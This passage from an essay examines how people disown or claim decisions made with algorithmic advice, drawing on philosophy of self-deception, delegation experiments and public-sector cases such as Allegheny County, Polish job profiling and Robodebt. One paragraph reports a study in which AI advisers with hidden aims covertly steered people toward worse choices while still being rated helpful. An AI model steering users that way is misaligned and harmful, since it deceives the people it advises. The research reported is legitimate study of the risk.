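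A view can be yours even if you might have been persuaded of the opposite. The philosopher G.A. Cohen noticed that he accepted a distinction that was popular at Oxford, where he had studied, and would probably have rejected it had he gone to Harvard. Most people's convictions owe something to accidents of this kind. Cohen worried about how much confidence he should have in the belief, and the same worry applies to an analyst's signature. Readers value the signature partly because they assume she reached her view independently. Cornelißen reports that the researchers think AI agents make that assumption less safe. If fifty analysts agree because the same agent persuaded them all, their agreement provides little more evidence than the agent's opinion alone.

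Persuasion is an even weaker defence when the adviser deliberately steers the person towards a bad choice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in everyday financial and emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI. Some of the AI advisers had the hidden aim of promoting an option the researchers had designed to be worse. These advisers moved people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions, yet at least three-quarters of participants called them helpful. These people had reasons for their choices and may have sincerely endorsed them, but their judgement had not protected them.

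The coin-flip trial cannot separate analysts who were persuaded from those who just went along, as Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge. Both groups would choose the agent's option and might repeat its argument later. In the film experiments, the model was instructed to answer briefly, so the results suggest that people will go along with an AI that offers no real argument. Researchers could try to tell the two groups apart by giving some analysts a weak argument for the assigned option. Analysts who weigh the arguments should accept the weak one less often, while those who just go along would accept both. Researchers could also show participants the best case for the other side after they had chosen, and see how many changed their minds.

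### When to expect each mistake

The same person could claim too large a role in one decision and disown another. No experiment described so far compares the conditions that lead to each mistake, so any account of those conditions is partly conjecture.

The format of the work probably affects whether people feel that they made the decision. In an open dialogue, a person asks questions, types instructions and edits drafts, so she remembers contributing and has reasons she can repeat. A caseworker who only presses "approve" may have seen just a few words of explanation. She is more likely to feel that the system decided, as people did in the experiments on automation. If this is right, adding a chat window to an approval screen could make reviewers feel more responsible without giving their judgement any more influence on the decision.

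A person's profession could make them more or less likely to claim a decision as their own. Estate agents sell their judgement, so they have more to lose than students do by admitting that a number on a sheet swayed them. A temporary worker who has to clear a queue of suspended payments has no reputation for judgement to protect, and may find it more comfortable to think that the computer decided.

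Outcomes probably also affect how much of a decision people claim. People generally take more credit for success than for failure, so they would tend to over-claim decisions that turn out well and disown those that turn out badly. The analysts never learned whether their recommendation worked, because the cooperative was fictional. If they had heard that the farms lost money, more of them might have remembered the agent's advice.

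Suppose a caseworker suspends a payment after discussing the claim with an AI assistant. She may say that she spotted the fraud if the claimant turns out to be guilty, but that the system flagged him if he turns out to be innocent. Researchers could test for this by asking reviewers how much they contributed to a decision, telling them a randomly assigned outcome, and asking again. Each reviewer's actual contribution would already be fixed, so if those who heard bad news lowered their estimates more than those who heard good news, the news must have caused the difference.

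## When disowning a decision is self-deception

Suppose a benefits caseworker stops a payment to someone who turns out to be entitled to it, then says that the system decided. She is deceiving herself only if she sincerely but wrongly believes this, and some motive keeps her believing it despite the evidence she has.

Most philosophers would accept something like this description, but they disagree about what has to happen in her mind. This disagreement affects what a researcher should look for.

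### Does she know the truth?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* describes the traditional model, on which deceiving yourself is like deceiving someone else. On this model, the caseworker would have to know that she decided and deliberately get herself to believe that she didn't. This seems impossible, because she would have to hold contradictory beliefs and fall for her own trick.

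The American philosopher Donald Davidson kept most of this model and tried to show how it could work. In *Deception and Division*, Davidson (1985) gives the example of Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor has said discouraging things. Carlos knows he will probably fail again. The thought is painful, so he has a reason to want to believe he will pass, though not a reason to think it true. He dwells on his own charm and on knowing the examiner, and comes to believe he will pass. But he is still aware the evidence is against him, and that awareness keeps him working to maintain the happier belief.

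The caseworker could be in the same state. She rejected two recommendations last week, so she has good evidence that she can refuse. It hurts her to think that she stopped an innocent man's money, so when the case comes to mind, she thinks about the warning on the screen and turns her attention away from the two rejections. For Davidson, this can be enough for self-deception if she does it to change what she believes. If she forgot the rejections, she would have succeeded in deceiving herself, but she might no longer be irrational, because nothing in her mind would contradict her belief.

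Davidson explains how the contradictory beliefs can coexist by supposing a boundary between them. The caseworker can believe both that she decided and that she didn't, as long as she never puts the two beliefs together. The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre had already raised a problem for ideas of this kind. Freud held that a "censor" keeps unwelcome impulses out of consciousness. Sartre replied in *Bad Faith* that the censor must know what it is hiding in order to hide it, so Freud had only moved the self-deception to another part of the mind. Davidson calls his boundaries "conceptual aids" and doesn't expect anyone to find them by looking inward. That avoids Sartre's objection, but it describes the caseworker's conflict more than it explains how she maintains it.

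Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, argues that she need never have believed the truth at all. He thinks that four conditions are enough for someone to deceive herself in acquiring a belief:

- The belief is false.
- A motive biases how she treats the relevant evidence.
- This biased treatment causes the belief, and not by some fluke.
- The evidence she has supports the opposite belief better.

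Mele describes several ways a wish can bias how someone treats evidence, and a caseworker who would rather not have decided could fall into all of them. She could play down the reject button by assuming it is only for technical faults. When her manager reminds staff that every decision is theirs, she could take this as proof that the system really decides and the office wants someone to blame. Whenever she remembers the case, she could think only about the risk warning. Or she could ask colleagues who approve everything how much choice they have, and never open the official guidance. She could do all of this without knowing the truth or intending to fool herself.

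There is experimental evidence that motives can work this way. Mele cites a 1987 study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, and this difference was much smaller among the men. When the article described a milder danger, women who consumed a lot of caffeine were as convinced as women who consumed little.

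The version with the milder danger is important because people can misjudge evidence without any motive. Mele notes that vivid information has too much influence on beliefs, and a red warning on a screen is more vivid than the memory of a dull file. A caseworker could exaggerate the system's part in the decision for that reason alone. To show that she is deceiving herself, a researcher would need to find that she exaggerates more when she has more to gain from the belief.

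### Treating yourself as part of the process

Sartre's own account concerns how people avoid facing their freedom. He describes a woman on a first date who knows she will have to make a decision about the man sooner or later, but would rather put it off. He takes her hand. Leaving it there would encourage him, and withdrawing it would spoil the evening. She leaves it there without noticing, because she has begun talking about life in the loftiest terms. Her hand rests in his like a thing, "neither consenting nor resisting".

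A caseworker in bad faith would treat her own hand on the mouse in much the same way. A case arrives, her finger moves, a payment stops, and she thinks of herself as one more component between the database and the bank. Sartre also describes the opposite escape, in which a person feels that her real self is above anything she does and so beyond criticism. The caseworker might admit that she pressed the button but feel that it had little to do with her, since she is really someone who helps people.

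Sartre's account of bad faith captures the vague feeling that "I did not really decide" better than Davidson's or Mele's account does, because the person approving need not misread any evidence about buttons or guidance. But the woman in Sartre's example can easily withdraw her hand. A temporary worker whose manager has ordered her to suspend every flagged claim would be mostly right to describe herself as a component of the process. Anyone accusing her of bad faith first needs to know how much choice she had.

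Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. A liar may give herself away, has to think harder and risks punishment if caught. Someone who believes her own story avoids the first two problems and may be punished less if the story turns out to be false. A caseworker who has convinced herself that the system decided will therefore sound more honest when an angry claimant rings.

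In a 2006 review of experiments, Bond and DePaulo found that people distinguished lies from truths only slightly better than chance. Most of those people were judging strangers, however, and a manager who has worked with the caseworker for years may do better. Explaining why people can deceive themselves also doesn't show that this caseworker has done so.

If she has deceived herself in order to mislead others, her sincerity may not make her less guilty. Davidson discusses this in a later essay, *Who is Fooled?*, using the American government's secret sale of arms to Iran in the 1980s. The journalist William Safire had written that President Reagan lied to himself about the deal, while George Bush, who claimed to have been "out of the loop", lied only to investigators and the public. Davidson finds little to excuse Reagan if he persuaded himself so that he could mislead the investigators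 in good faith, even though he seems the more innocent of the two. Reagan would then have used his future self as an honest messenger. Davidson adds that nobody knows whether this was Reagan's motive, and that it may have been vanity.

### What people gain by not having decided

The best-known evidence that people want to pass responsibility to someone else comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram. In his first published experiment, in 1963, an experimenter told 40 men to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but 26 of the men went all the way to 450 volts. Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* (1974) argues that people in this position enter an "agentic state", seeing themselves as carrying out another person's wishes and no longer feeling responsible for what they do.

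His own data support this only in part. When he asked participants to divide responsibility for the shocks, those who had refused to continue gave themselves 48% on average, and those who had obeyed gave themselves 36%. But both groups gave the experimenter about the same share, 39% and 38%. The obedient participants assigned more responsibility to the victim, 25% compared with 13% among those who refused. A caseworker might similarly find it easier to blame the claimant, who should have told the office about his travels, than to blame the system.

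Some critics doubt that the agentic state exists. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific goals. They point out that the instruction most like an order, "You have no other choice, you must go on", was the least effective. In Jerry Burger's partial replication, nobody who reached that instruction continued. If Haslam and Reicher are right, a caseworker who approves suspensions may do so because she believes in stopping fraud. She would then have little reason to disown her decisions until one went wrong.

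The psychologist Albert Bandura describes a less dramatic process, which he calls "displacement of responsibility". People normally feel bad when they break their own moral standards, but they can avoid the feeling by attributing their actions to an authority. Bandura, Michael Osofsky and Philip Zimbardo tested this idea in 2005 with staff at prisons in three southern American states. Members of the execution teams were more inclined to deny personal responsibility than both guards who had no part in executions and staff who comforted the families. Bandura's theory predicts this, but prisons may also have chosen people for the execution teams who already thought that way.

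Economists have studied the same motive by letting people delegate a selfish choice. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber had participants decide repeatedly how much money to share with another person, either directly or by hiring an agent to choose. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and often close to nothing. Participants could hire the agents who shared least, so they didn't have to tell anyone to be selfish.

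Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, also let the victims of an unfair choice punish other players. In each group of four, one player could give everyone five points, or give herself and a partner nine each and the other two one each. She could also leave the choice to the partner. When the partner chose the unfair split, the victims mostly punished the partner. Players seem to have expected this, since more than half delegated when the victims could punish, compared with fewer than one in five when the victims could not.

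These experiments show that people will use someone else to avoid responsibility, and that it can work. But the system only recommends, and the caseworker makes the final choice, so she is less like the player who delegates than like the partner, who got most of the blame.

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) replaced the human agent with a machine. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number they reported. When they reported the numbers themselves, 95% were honest. In the other groups, a machine did the reporting and participants told it how. About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each number, about 50% when they chose examples to train the machine, and only about 15% when they set a dial between accuracy and profit. This experiment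 had 597 participants. Another experiment, in which 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating less uncomfortable. A participant who writes a rule has to tell the machine to report a two as a six, whereas one who uses a dial can ask for profit without specifying the lie. The size of the effect makes this fairly convincing, although some participants may have taken the "maximize profit" setting as a sign that the researchers were happy for them to use it. The experiment also didn't measure what people believed afterwards, so participants who turned the dial to profit may have known they were cheating.

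Vague instructions may do more to make people cheat than the machine itself. In a further experiment, 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more cheating from a machine than from a person. A caseworker can read on the screen that approving will suspend the payment, so the action is not vague. The official who decides how many claims the system should flag, without ever seeing a claimant's name, is more like the person turning the dial.

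### Whether the excuse works on others

Saying that she followed the system will protect the caseworker from blame only if other people accept the excuse. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior*, tested this with real money. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Before choosing, some read advice from a person or from GPT-4 to take either the selfish or the generous option. Another 633 people, representative of the American population, then judged every combination of advice and choice. For each combination, they could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the person who had chosen.

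| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Selfish advice from a person | 4.35 |
| Selfish advice from an AI | 4.33 |
| Generous advice from a person | 6.21 |
| Generous advice from an AI | 6.03 |

Following selfish advice reduced the average punishment by about a fifth, from about 65p to 52p, and it made no difference whether the advice came from a person or an AI. The judges also rated responsibility on a scale from 0 (entirely the decision-maker) to 100 (entirely the adviser). When people had followed selfish advice, the average rating was 38 for a human adviser and 36 for an AI, so the judges still put most of the responsibility on the person who chose.

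People who ignored generous advice and chose selfishly got the harshest punishment. This could give a caseworker a reason both to approve recommendations and to disown them afterwards. She can expect slightly less blame for wrongly stopping a payment on the system's advice than for wrongly stopping one against it.

The judges in this experiment knew that the decision-maker had been free to ignore the advice. A claimant on the telephone doesn't know whether the caseworker could have overridden the system. When she tells him that the system decided, he may think she had no choice, which is a much better excuse than having followed advice. That excuse probably works best on people who cannot check it, but Leib and colleagues did not test it.

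In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), people even seemed to accept more blame when they worked with an AI than with a human colleague. Across four studies, 1,801 people read about a bank employee whose teammate was either a human or an AI. The team had made a mistake with customers' loans, such as discriminating against some applicants. In one study, 601 people divided responsibility between the two teammates after imagining either that they were the employee themselves or that someone called Jo was.

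Participants who imagined being on the team gave themselves 56 points out of 100 when their partner was an AI and 45 when it was a colleague. They gave Jo 64 with an AI and 55 with a colleague. In another of the studies, the belief that an AI has less freedom to act than a person accounted for a little under half of the extra blame humans received.

Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that the effect is strong enough to overcome people's tendency to protect themselves. But the participants had very little to protect themselves from, since they had not rejected anyone's loan and had no job or reputation to lose. Even so, they took about eight points less blame than they gave Jo when the partner was an AI, and ten points less when it was a colleague. The AI made them accept more blame, but they still favoured themselves over Jo about as much as they did with a colleague.

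It is also unclear how much blame they should have accepted. The researchers say that an even split would have been rational, since the story gave no reason to blame either team member. That makes sense for two colleagues, but many people think that software can't be morally responsible for anything. On that view, someone who gives the AI 44 points is still excusing the humans, although some of the blame might belong to managers or developers, who weren't on the scale.

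These experiments suggest that "the AI told me to" is a weak excuse when others know you could have refused. The managers at the Israeli cheese factory were no more forgiving of an operator who had obeyed a faulty sensor. People seem partly aware of this. Leib and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advisers to algorithms.

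The caseworker might still disown the decision to reduce her blame slightly, or because she hopes the claimant won't learn about the other button. But a private motive fits this evidence best. She has to live with the thought that she took away an innocent person's income, and believing that the system did it makes that easier, even if nobody else agrees. If this is her main motive, we should expect her to disown the decision in her own mind as well as in conversation, which researchers can test.

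### Testing whether she means it

Paying people for accurate answers is one way to find out what they believe. A researcher could ask the caseworker how many of her last twenty approvals she would still have made if the system had recommended the opposite, estimate the true number using invented claims and randomised recommendations, and pay her more the closer she gets. If she understates her part only when she isn't paid for accuracy, that answer was probably an excuse, or just careless. If she still understates it when an accurate answer would earn her £50, she probably believes what she is saying.

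Asking her directly whether she could have rejected a recommendation would be less useful. She would almost certainly say yes if offered money for a correct answer, but the self-deceiver whom Mele and Davidson describe can protect her belief by paying attention to other things. She might answer correctly and still never think of her authority when she remembers the claimant. Asking her to describe the case in her own words, before anyone mentions her authority, would show whether she brings it up herself.

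Researchers can also compare what people say in public and in private, as *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* did with answers to moral dilemmas. If the caseworker blames the system to her manager but not on an anonymous form, she is making an excuse. If she blames it in both places, that would still not prove that she believes what she says. Mele discusses a rival view, from the philosopher Robert Audi, that self-deceivers unconsciously believe the truth but sincerely say things they don't believe. If Audi is right, even an honest private answer could fail to show what she believes.

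Some psychologists have tried to get around this by measuring bodily reactions. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices and found that some who failed to recognise their own voice still showed the skin response that normally goes with recognising it. They concluded that these people believed both that the voice was theirs and that it wasn't. Mele objects that the body may react to a familiar sound without the person having any belief about it, and other researchers found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances. Similarly, a caseworker who sweats when asked "Did you decide?" may only be nervous, so the sweating wouldn't show that they believe they decided.

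A 1984 experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky is a better model. Participants held a forearm in very cold water for as long as they could bear, then did it again after being told either that lasting longer or that giving up sooner would indicate a healthy heart. People tended to change in whichever direction was good news, and most denied that they had tried to. Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of them secretly knew they had tried, but Mele argues that the wish for a healthy heart can explain both the change and a sincere denial. The experiment is convincing because the researchers varied which change was good news. Researchers could study reviewers in a similar way by varying how much harm their mistakes cause.

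Memory tests could show whether reviewers' accounts change over time. In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, Carlson and colleagues (2020) reported five experiments in which 3,190 people divided money and later tried to recall how much they had given away. They tended to remember being more generous than they were, even when they could earn money for remembering correctly. This happened mainly among people who had given less than they personally considered fair, and it disappeared when they did not feel responsible for the division. A benefits office could record which files a caseworker opened and ask her about them a month later. If she is just forgetful, she should make similar mistakes about harmless and harmful cases, whereas if she is protecting herself, her mistakes about the harmful ones should make her own part look smaller.

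The last approach is to test whether reviewers disown decisions that turn out badly and claim those that turn out well. The studies by Nyilasy and colleagues cannot show this because every team in them had made a mistake. A researcher could tell reviewers randomly chosen outcomes to see whether bad news changes their accounts of who decided. To find out whether the reviewers believed their new accounts, the researcher would also need to use private answers or payments.

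None of the studies discussed so far has used these tests to check whether people who review AI recommendations sincerely disown their decisions. Douer and Meyer came closest when they compared people's ratings of their own contribution with their actual contribution, but these people were playing factory inspectors in a game about coloured rectangles and had done nothing they needed to excuse. There is good evidence that motives distort beliefs and memories, and that people like to leave unpleasant or dishonest tasks to others. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that reviewers deceive themselves about approving recommendations, but this is still a guess.

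A fairly simple experiment could settle much of the question. Reviewers would judge invented claims that they believed were real. The researcher would then tell them that some of their approvals, chosen at random, had caused serious hardship and that the others had caused none. A week later, reviewers would privately report how much their own judgement had contributed to each decision, and be paid for accuracy. If they understated their part in the approvals that seemed to have hurt someone, but not in the harmless ones, self-deception would be the best explanation. The deception would need ethical review, and the researcher would have to tell everyone the truth at the end.

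## What officials do and say when an algorithm scores their cases

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence from real work comes from public offices where officials already use scores. Records from these offices show how often officials disagreed with a system, and a few researchers have listened to officials while they worked. Some officials regularly overrode the system, while others approved nearly everything it recommended.

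### How discretion moves to the people who build the system

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky called teachers, police officers, judges and caseworkers "street-level bureaucrats". As Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller explain in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (2021), these officials meet citizens directly, have some discretion in applying the rules, and make decisions that can change people's lives. A caseworker uses this discretion when she continues a claimant's payments because he tells her he was only abroad to nurse his mother.

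In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that computers were moving this discretion from officials to the people who design the software. Officials first become "screen-level" bureaucrats, who fill in the fields the software requires. Later the software makes the routine decisions itself. Its designers decide in advance, for all claimants, what counts as evidence that someone has emigrated. Bovens and Zouridis called these designers "system-level bureaucrats" and worried that they were writing rules, much as legislators do, without having to answer to voters.

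If they are right, a caseworker who says "the system decided" may be partly correct, because someone else made much of the decision before the case reached her, though she may be wrong about who made it.

In 2014, Poland's employment offices began using software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could get. The law required offices to match help to each person's needs. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, used internal documents and interviews to find out how the labour ministry had turned this requirement into a formula. The software scored each questionnaire answer from 0 to 8, and the ministry adjusted the formula until about 60% of people would land in profile II and 20% in each of the others. It later changed the target to 15–70–15 without telling the public, and expected this to affect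 the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed.

So the discretion had moved mainly to the ministry, rather than to the programmers and statisticians whom Bovens and Zouridis had in mind. A counsellor who told a man "the computer put you in profile III" would probably have been unknowingly hiding a political choice about how many people to help.

Automation doesn't always remove discretion from frontline staff. Flügge and colleagues cite research showing that caseworkers still choose what information to record, and so influence the data an algorithm uses. Saxena and Guha (2023) think algorithms shift discretion further away from staff, but they note in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* that officials have fitted several digital tools into their existing habits without much change to how their agencies are run.

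### Child-welfare workers who disagreed with the score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a telephone hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. In August 2016 it introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to estimate the risk to each child and shows a score from 1 to 20 to the staff who decide whether to investigate. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval to drop it.

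For more than a year, a software fault gave some cases the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. This comparison is close to an ideal test of causal responsibility, which would change the recommendation and keep the file the same, although the errors weren't random.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those labeled by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They seem to have had good reasons, because more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led the county to provide services, compared with 15% of the others.

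The tool influenced these workers, although they were not rubber-stamping its scores. They investigated 58% of the cases that would have deserved the mandatory label before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%. They were also less good at clearing families whose scores were too high. More than half of the families with a mistaken mandatory label still faced an investigation, and we don't know how many would have avoided one without the label.

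De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still open the original records, where the information was correct, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. The second advantage will fade as those staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline workers, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than did the decisions of senior colleagues who had once worked without scores. Workers who have never screened a call without a score may also find it harder to judge what they would have decided on their own.

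Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied the same county over a longer period and reported that supervisors, who make the final decision, dropped the cases of 21% of children with a mandatory label. De-Arteaga's figures imply a higher rate, 34%, probably because the two teams selected and counted cases differently. Either way, supervisors often overrode the label, even though they had to document their reasons.

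Cheng and colleagues also compared the staff's decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. The county later sent them better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published an *Extended Analysis* with corrected figures.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
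| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The researchers are right to conclude that staff reduced the tool's racial disparity compared with a policy of obeying the tool, but the county never had such a policy. The gap was almost the same before the tool arrived, so staff may have reduced the disparity mostly by continuing to judge cases as they always had. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022) describes one worker who looked at parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". This worker could have narrowed the gap without intending to.

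It is less clear whether the staff judged better than the tool. Cheng and colleagues first found that the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate. With corrected data, the tool was 2 points less accurate, and they withdrew any firm conclusion.

Scores can also improve staff decisions. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to an algorithm's scores reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

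### Listening to the decision

Meeting transcripts are better evidence of what officials think they are doing than decision records, which don't show it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of abuse or neglect. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the predicted chance that a child would be removed from home within two years. Teams that could see the score were supposed to discuss the case and reach a view before looking at it, so the procedure was a judge-first design.

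When the score supported their view, the caseworkers accepted it and moved on. One said the score "sounds about right", and Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that agreed with the team. Scores in the middle of the range didn't help them much. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means."

Caseworkers considered the score most carefully when it differed from what they had expected, and they then looked for faults in the tool. They said that it gave too much weight to a family's history or to alcohol, or that it did not account for the particular situation. These objections were often reasonable, because the score was not based on the current report, which could contain important information such as a child's injuries.

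But some of their explanations were wrong. One caseworker thought a score was low because the family's only history was a single drink-driving charge, but the tool didn't use parents' criminal records. Like the students who overrated their own skill as factory inspectors, the caseworkers may have trusted themselves too much. They examined how the tool reached a score only when the score differed from their own judgment, so they could easily go on believing they were right.

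A high score changed the decision in only two of the discussions. In one, the team had planned to drop a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, one member urged the others to think again about cuts that might have come from scratching. In the other, a caseworker felt uncomfortable dropping an allegation of sexual abuse because of a score of 20, and the team alerted colleagues already investigating the family. Across all the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between the scores and the decisions.

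The caseworkers knew researchers were recording them, so they may have discussed cases more carefully than usual. The tool was also new, and after several years of scores that usually seem right, the same teams might spend less time on the discussion that is meant to come first.

### Offices where almost everything goes through

Polish employment counsellors could also overrule the software, but they hardly ever did. According to ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, counsellors changed the software's profile in 0.58% of cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur give a less precise figure of under 4%. Still, 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one profile and so knew from experience that they could.

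Counsellors had several reasons not to change a profile. They had to type a justification, which the ministry might check, and they saw a warning that the system recorded every change. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and in 2015 most profiling interviews took four minutes or less. Unemployed people had no right to appeal against their profiles.

Douer and Meyer's formula, which measures how unpredictable a reviewer is once we know the recommendation, would give these counsellors a share of only about 0.04. This estimate uses the 0.58% figure and the ministry's intended 20–60–20 split, and assumes that changes were spread evenly. But the formula counts the profile as the system's contribution, even though the counsellors helped to produce it. The software filled in eight of the 24 answers from existing records, and the counsellor chose the other sixteen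 from options that the unemployed person couldn't see.

This gave her a good deal of influence. The question about why someone struggled to find work had no option for homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" when she thought the main problem was the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. A counsellor who understood the questionnaire could therefore steer people towards a profile without overriding the software, and the official figures would count her as agreeing with it.

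In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that researchers have paid too much attention to the mental limits that lead officials to over-rely on algorithms, such as automation bias, and too little to officials' working conditions. Using the Polish case, she identifies four kinds of influence on frontline oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The green warning and the crowded waiting list fit this argument. A counsellor who approves a doubtful profile because she has four minutes and doesn't want trouble with the ministry may know exactly what she is doing, so telling her about automation bias would not help much.

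Australia's Robodebt scheme often comes up in the same discussions, but many of its debts had no human reviewer. The government compared tax office records of benefit claimants' yearly income with the income claimants had reported each fortnight. Before 2016, officials examined mismatches and could ask employers for payslips. From 2016, claimants had to explain the difference themselves through an online system. If they didn't, the system could spread their yearly income evenly over the fortnights and calculate a debt.

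Suppose a woman earned $26,000 from July to December, then lost her job and claimed benefits until the following June. Averaging her earnings over the year would give her an income of $1,000 every fortnight, even when she had earned nothing, so she would seem to owe money. When Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he said that at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts had been claimed from about 433,000 people.

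Staff worked on some Robodebt cases, but the system raised other debts without them. No caseworker had made those decisions, so only the ministers and senior officials who had designed and defended the scheme could have disowned them.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, by contrast, officials did review the cases. The tax authority's risk model selected the applications for review, and Amnesty International found that officials received no explanation for the selections. The model didn't recommend an outcome, so an approval rate like the Polish one would mean little. Much of the harm came from a separate policy that could make parents repay the whole year's benefit if they had made a small mistake or failed to pay part of their own contribution. A parliamentary committee's 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority.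 Better-informed reviewers might have spared some families, but they would still have been applying a policy that ruined people over minor errors.

### What officials say about who decided

Some officials describe their part accurately. One of the Colorado caseworkers said of the score, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think," and the transcripts support this. A Polish counsellor who helped people through one of the vaguer questions also admitted her influence, telling the researchers, "Here we need to steer." The ministry's figures would not have shown this.

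*From satisficing to artificing* reports interviews with street-level officials about the algorithms they used. Most commonly, officials said they combined the tool with their own judgement. Some said they ignored it, and few said they deferred to it. This fits the evidence from Pennsylvania and Colorado. But an official who had deferred without noticing would also say she had used her own judgement, and many of the analysts in the coin-flip trial did much the same. We therefore can't tell from interviews alone which officials are overstating their own role.

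In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks reports that a manager at the Allegheny hotline told her that if a screener's research didn't match the score, the screener had usually missed something and should go back over the case. This can be good advice, but it could also lead screeners to deceive themselves about who decided. A screener who goes back looking for a reason to agree will probably find one, and may later remember the reason but forget that she went looking because of the score.

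Officials can also say they have little to decide. Flügge and colleagues cite a study by Wihlborg and others, who found that automated systems had made public officials into mediators rather than decision-makers. An official who can't change the result she explains is right to call herself a mediator, but if she could change it with a few minutes' work, the description would be an excuse, or perhaps a belief she finds comfortable.

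Unlike interviews, public inquiries can compare what people say with what they wrote at the time. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt that she had warned senior officials about the scheme in 2017, and the commission had her emails. Stuart Robert, who became the responsible minister in 2019, told the same inquiry that he had defended the scheme in public despite private misgivings, because he thought cabinet ministers had to support government policy. He was talking about whether the scheme worked, not about who had decided each case, but his evidence shows that a confident public statement can tell us little about what an official believes.

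Dutch officials come closer to sincerely disowning their decisions. They defended the demands for full repayment by saying that the law left them no choice. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, ruled that the tax authority could have reduced the amount. But until then the same court had upheld the strict approach, so an official who believed the judges was not deceiving herself. Anyone who had read a 2017 memo by Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits service, had less of an excuse. Palmen had warned that the service had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them.

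The Dutch officials also assigned responsibility for their decisions to the law rather than to an algorithm. None of the accounts from Poland, Australia, the Netherlands or the two American counties clearly shows an official who sincerely but wrongly believed that the system had decided. Such officials may well exist, but researchers have seldom asked officials privately who decided a particular case and then checked the answer against the file, and officials facing an inquiry have reason to choose their words carefully.

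### When an organisation hides behind a system

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe how a person or organisation responsible for an outcome can give part of the action to a technology, such as an algorithm, and use it to keep others from demanding an explanation when things go wrong. They call this "agency laundering". It hides where a decision came from, much as a money launderer hides the source of cash by passing it through a business.

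An organisation that harms someone by using a system evades responsibility only if it also makes that responsibility harder to see, for example by presenting the system as neutral or reliable. Rubel and colleagues discuss, among other cases, the use of algorithms to evaluate schoolteachers. A school district that dismisses a teacher because of a score has chosen to use the score and to treat it as a measure of good teaching. If the district answers the teacher's complaints by pointing to the algorithm, it avoids defending those choices.

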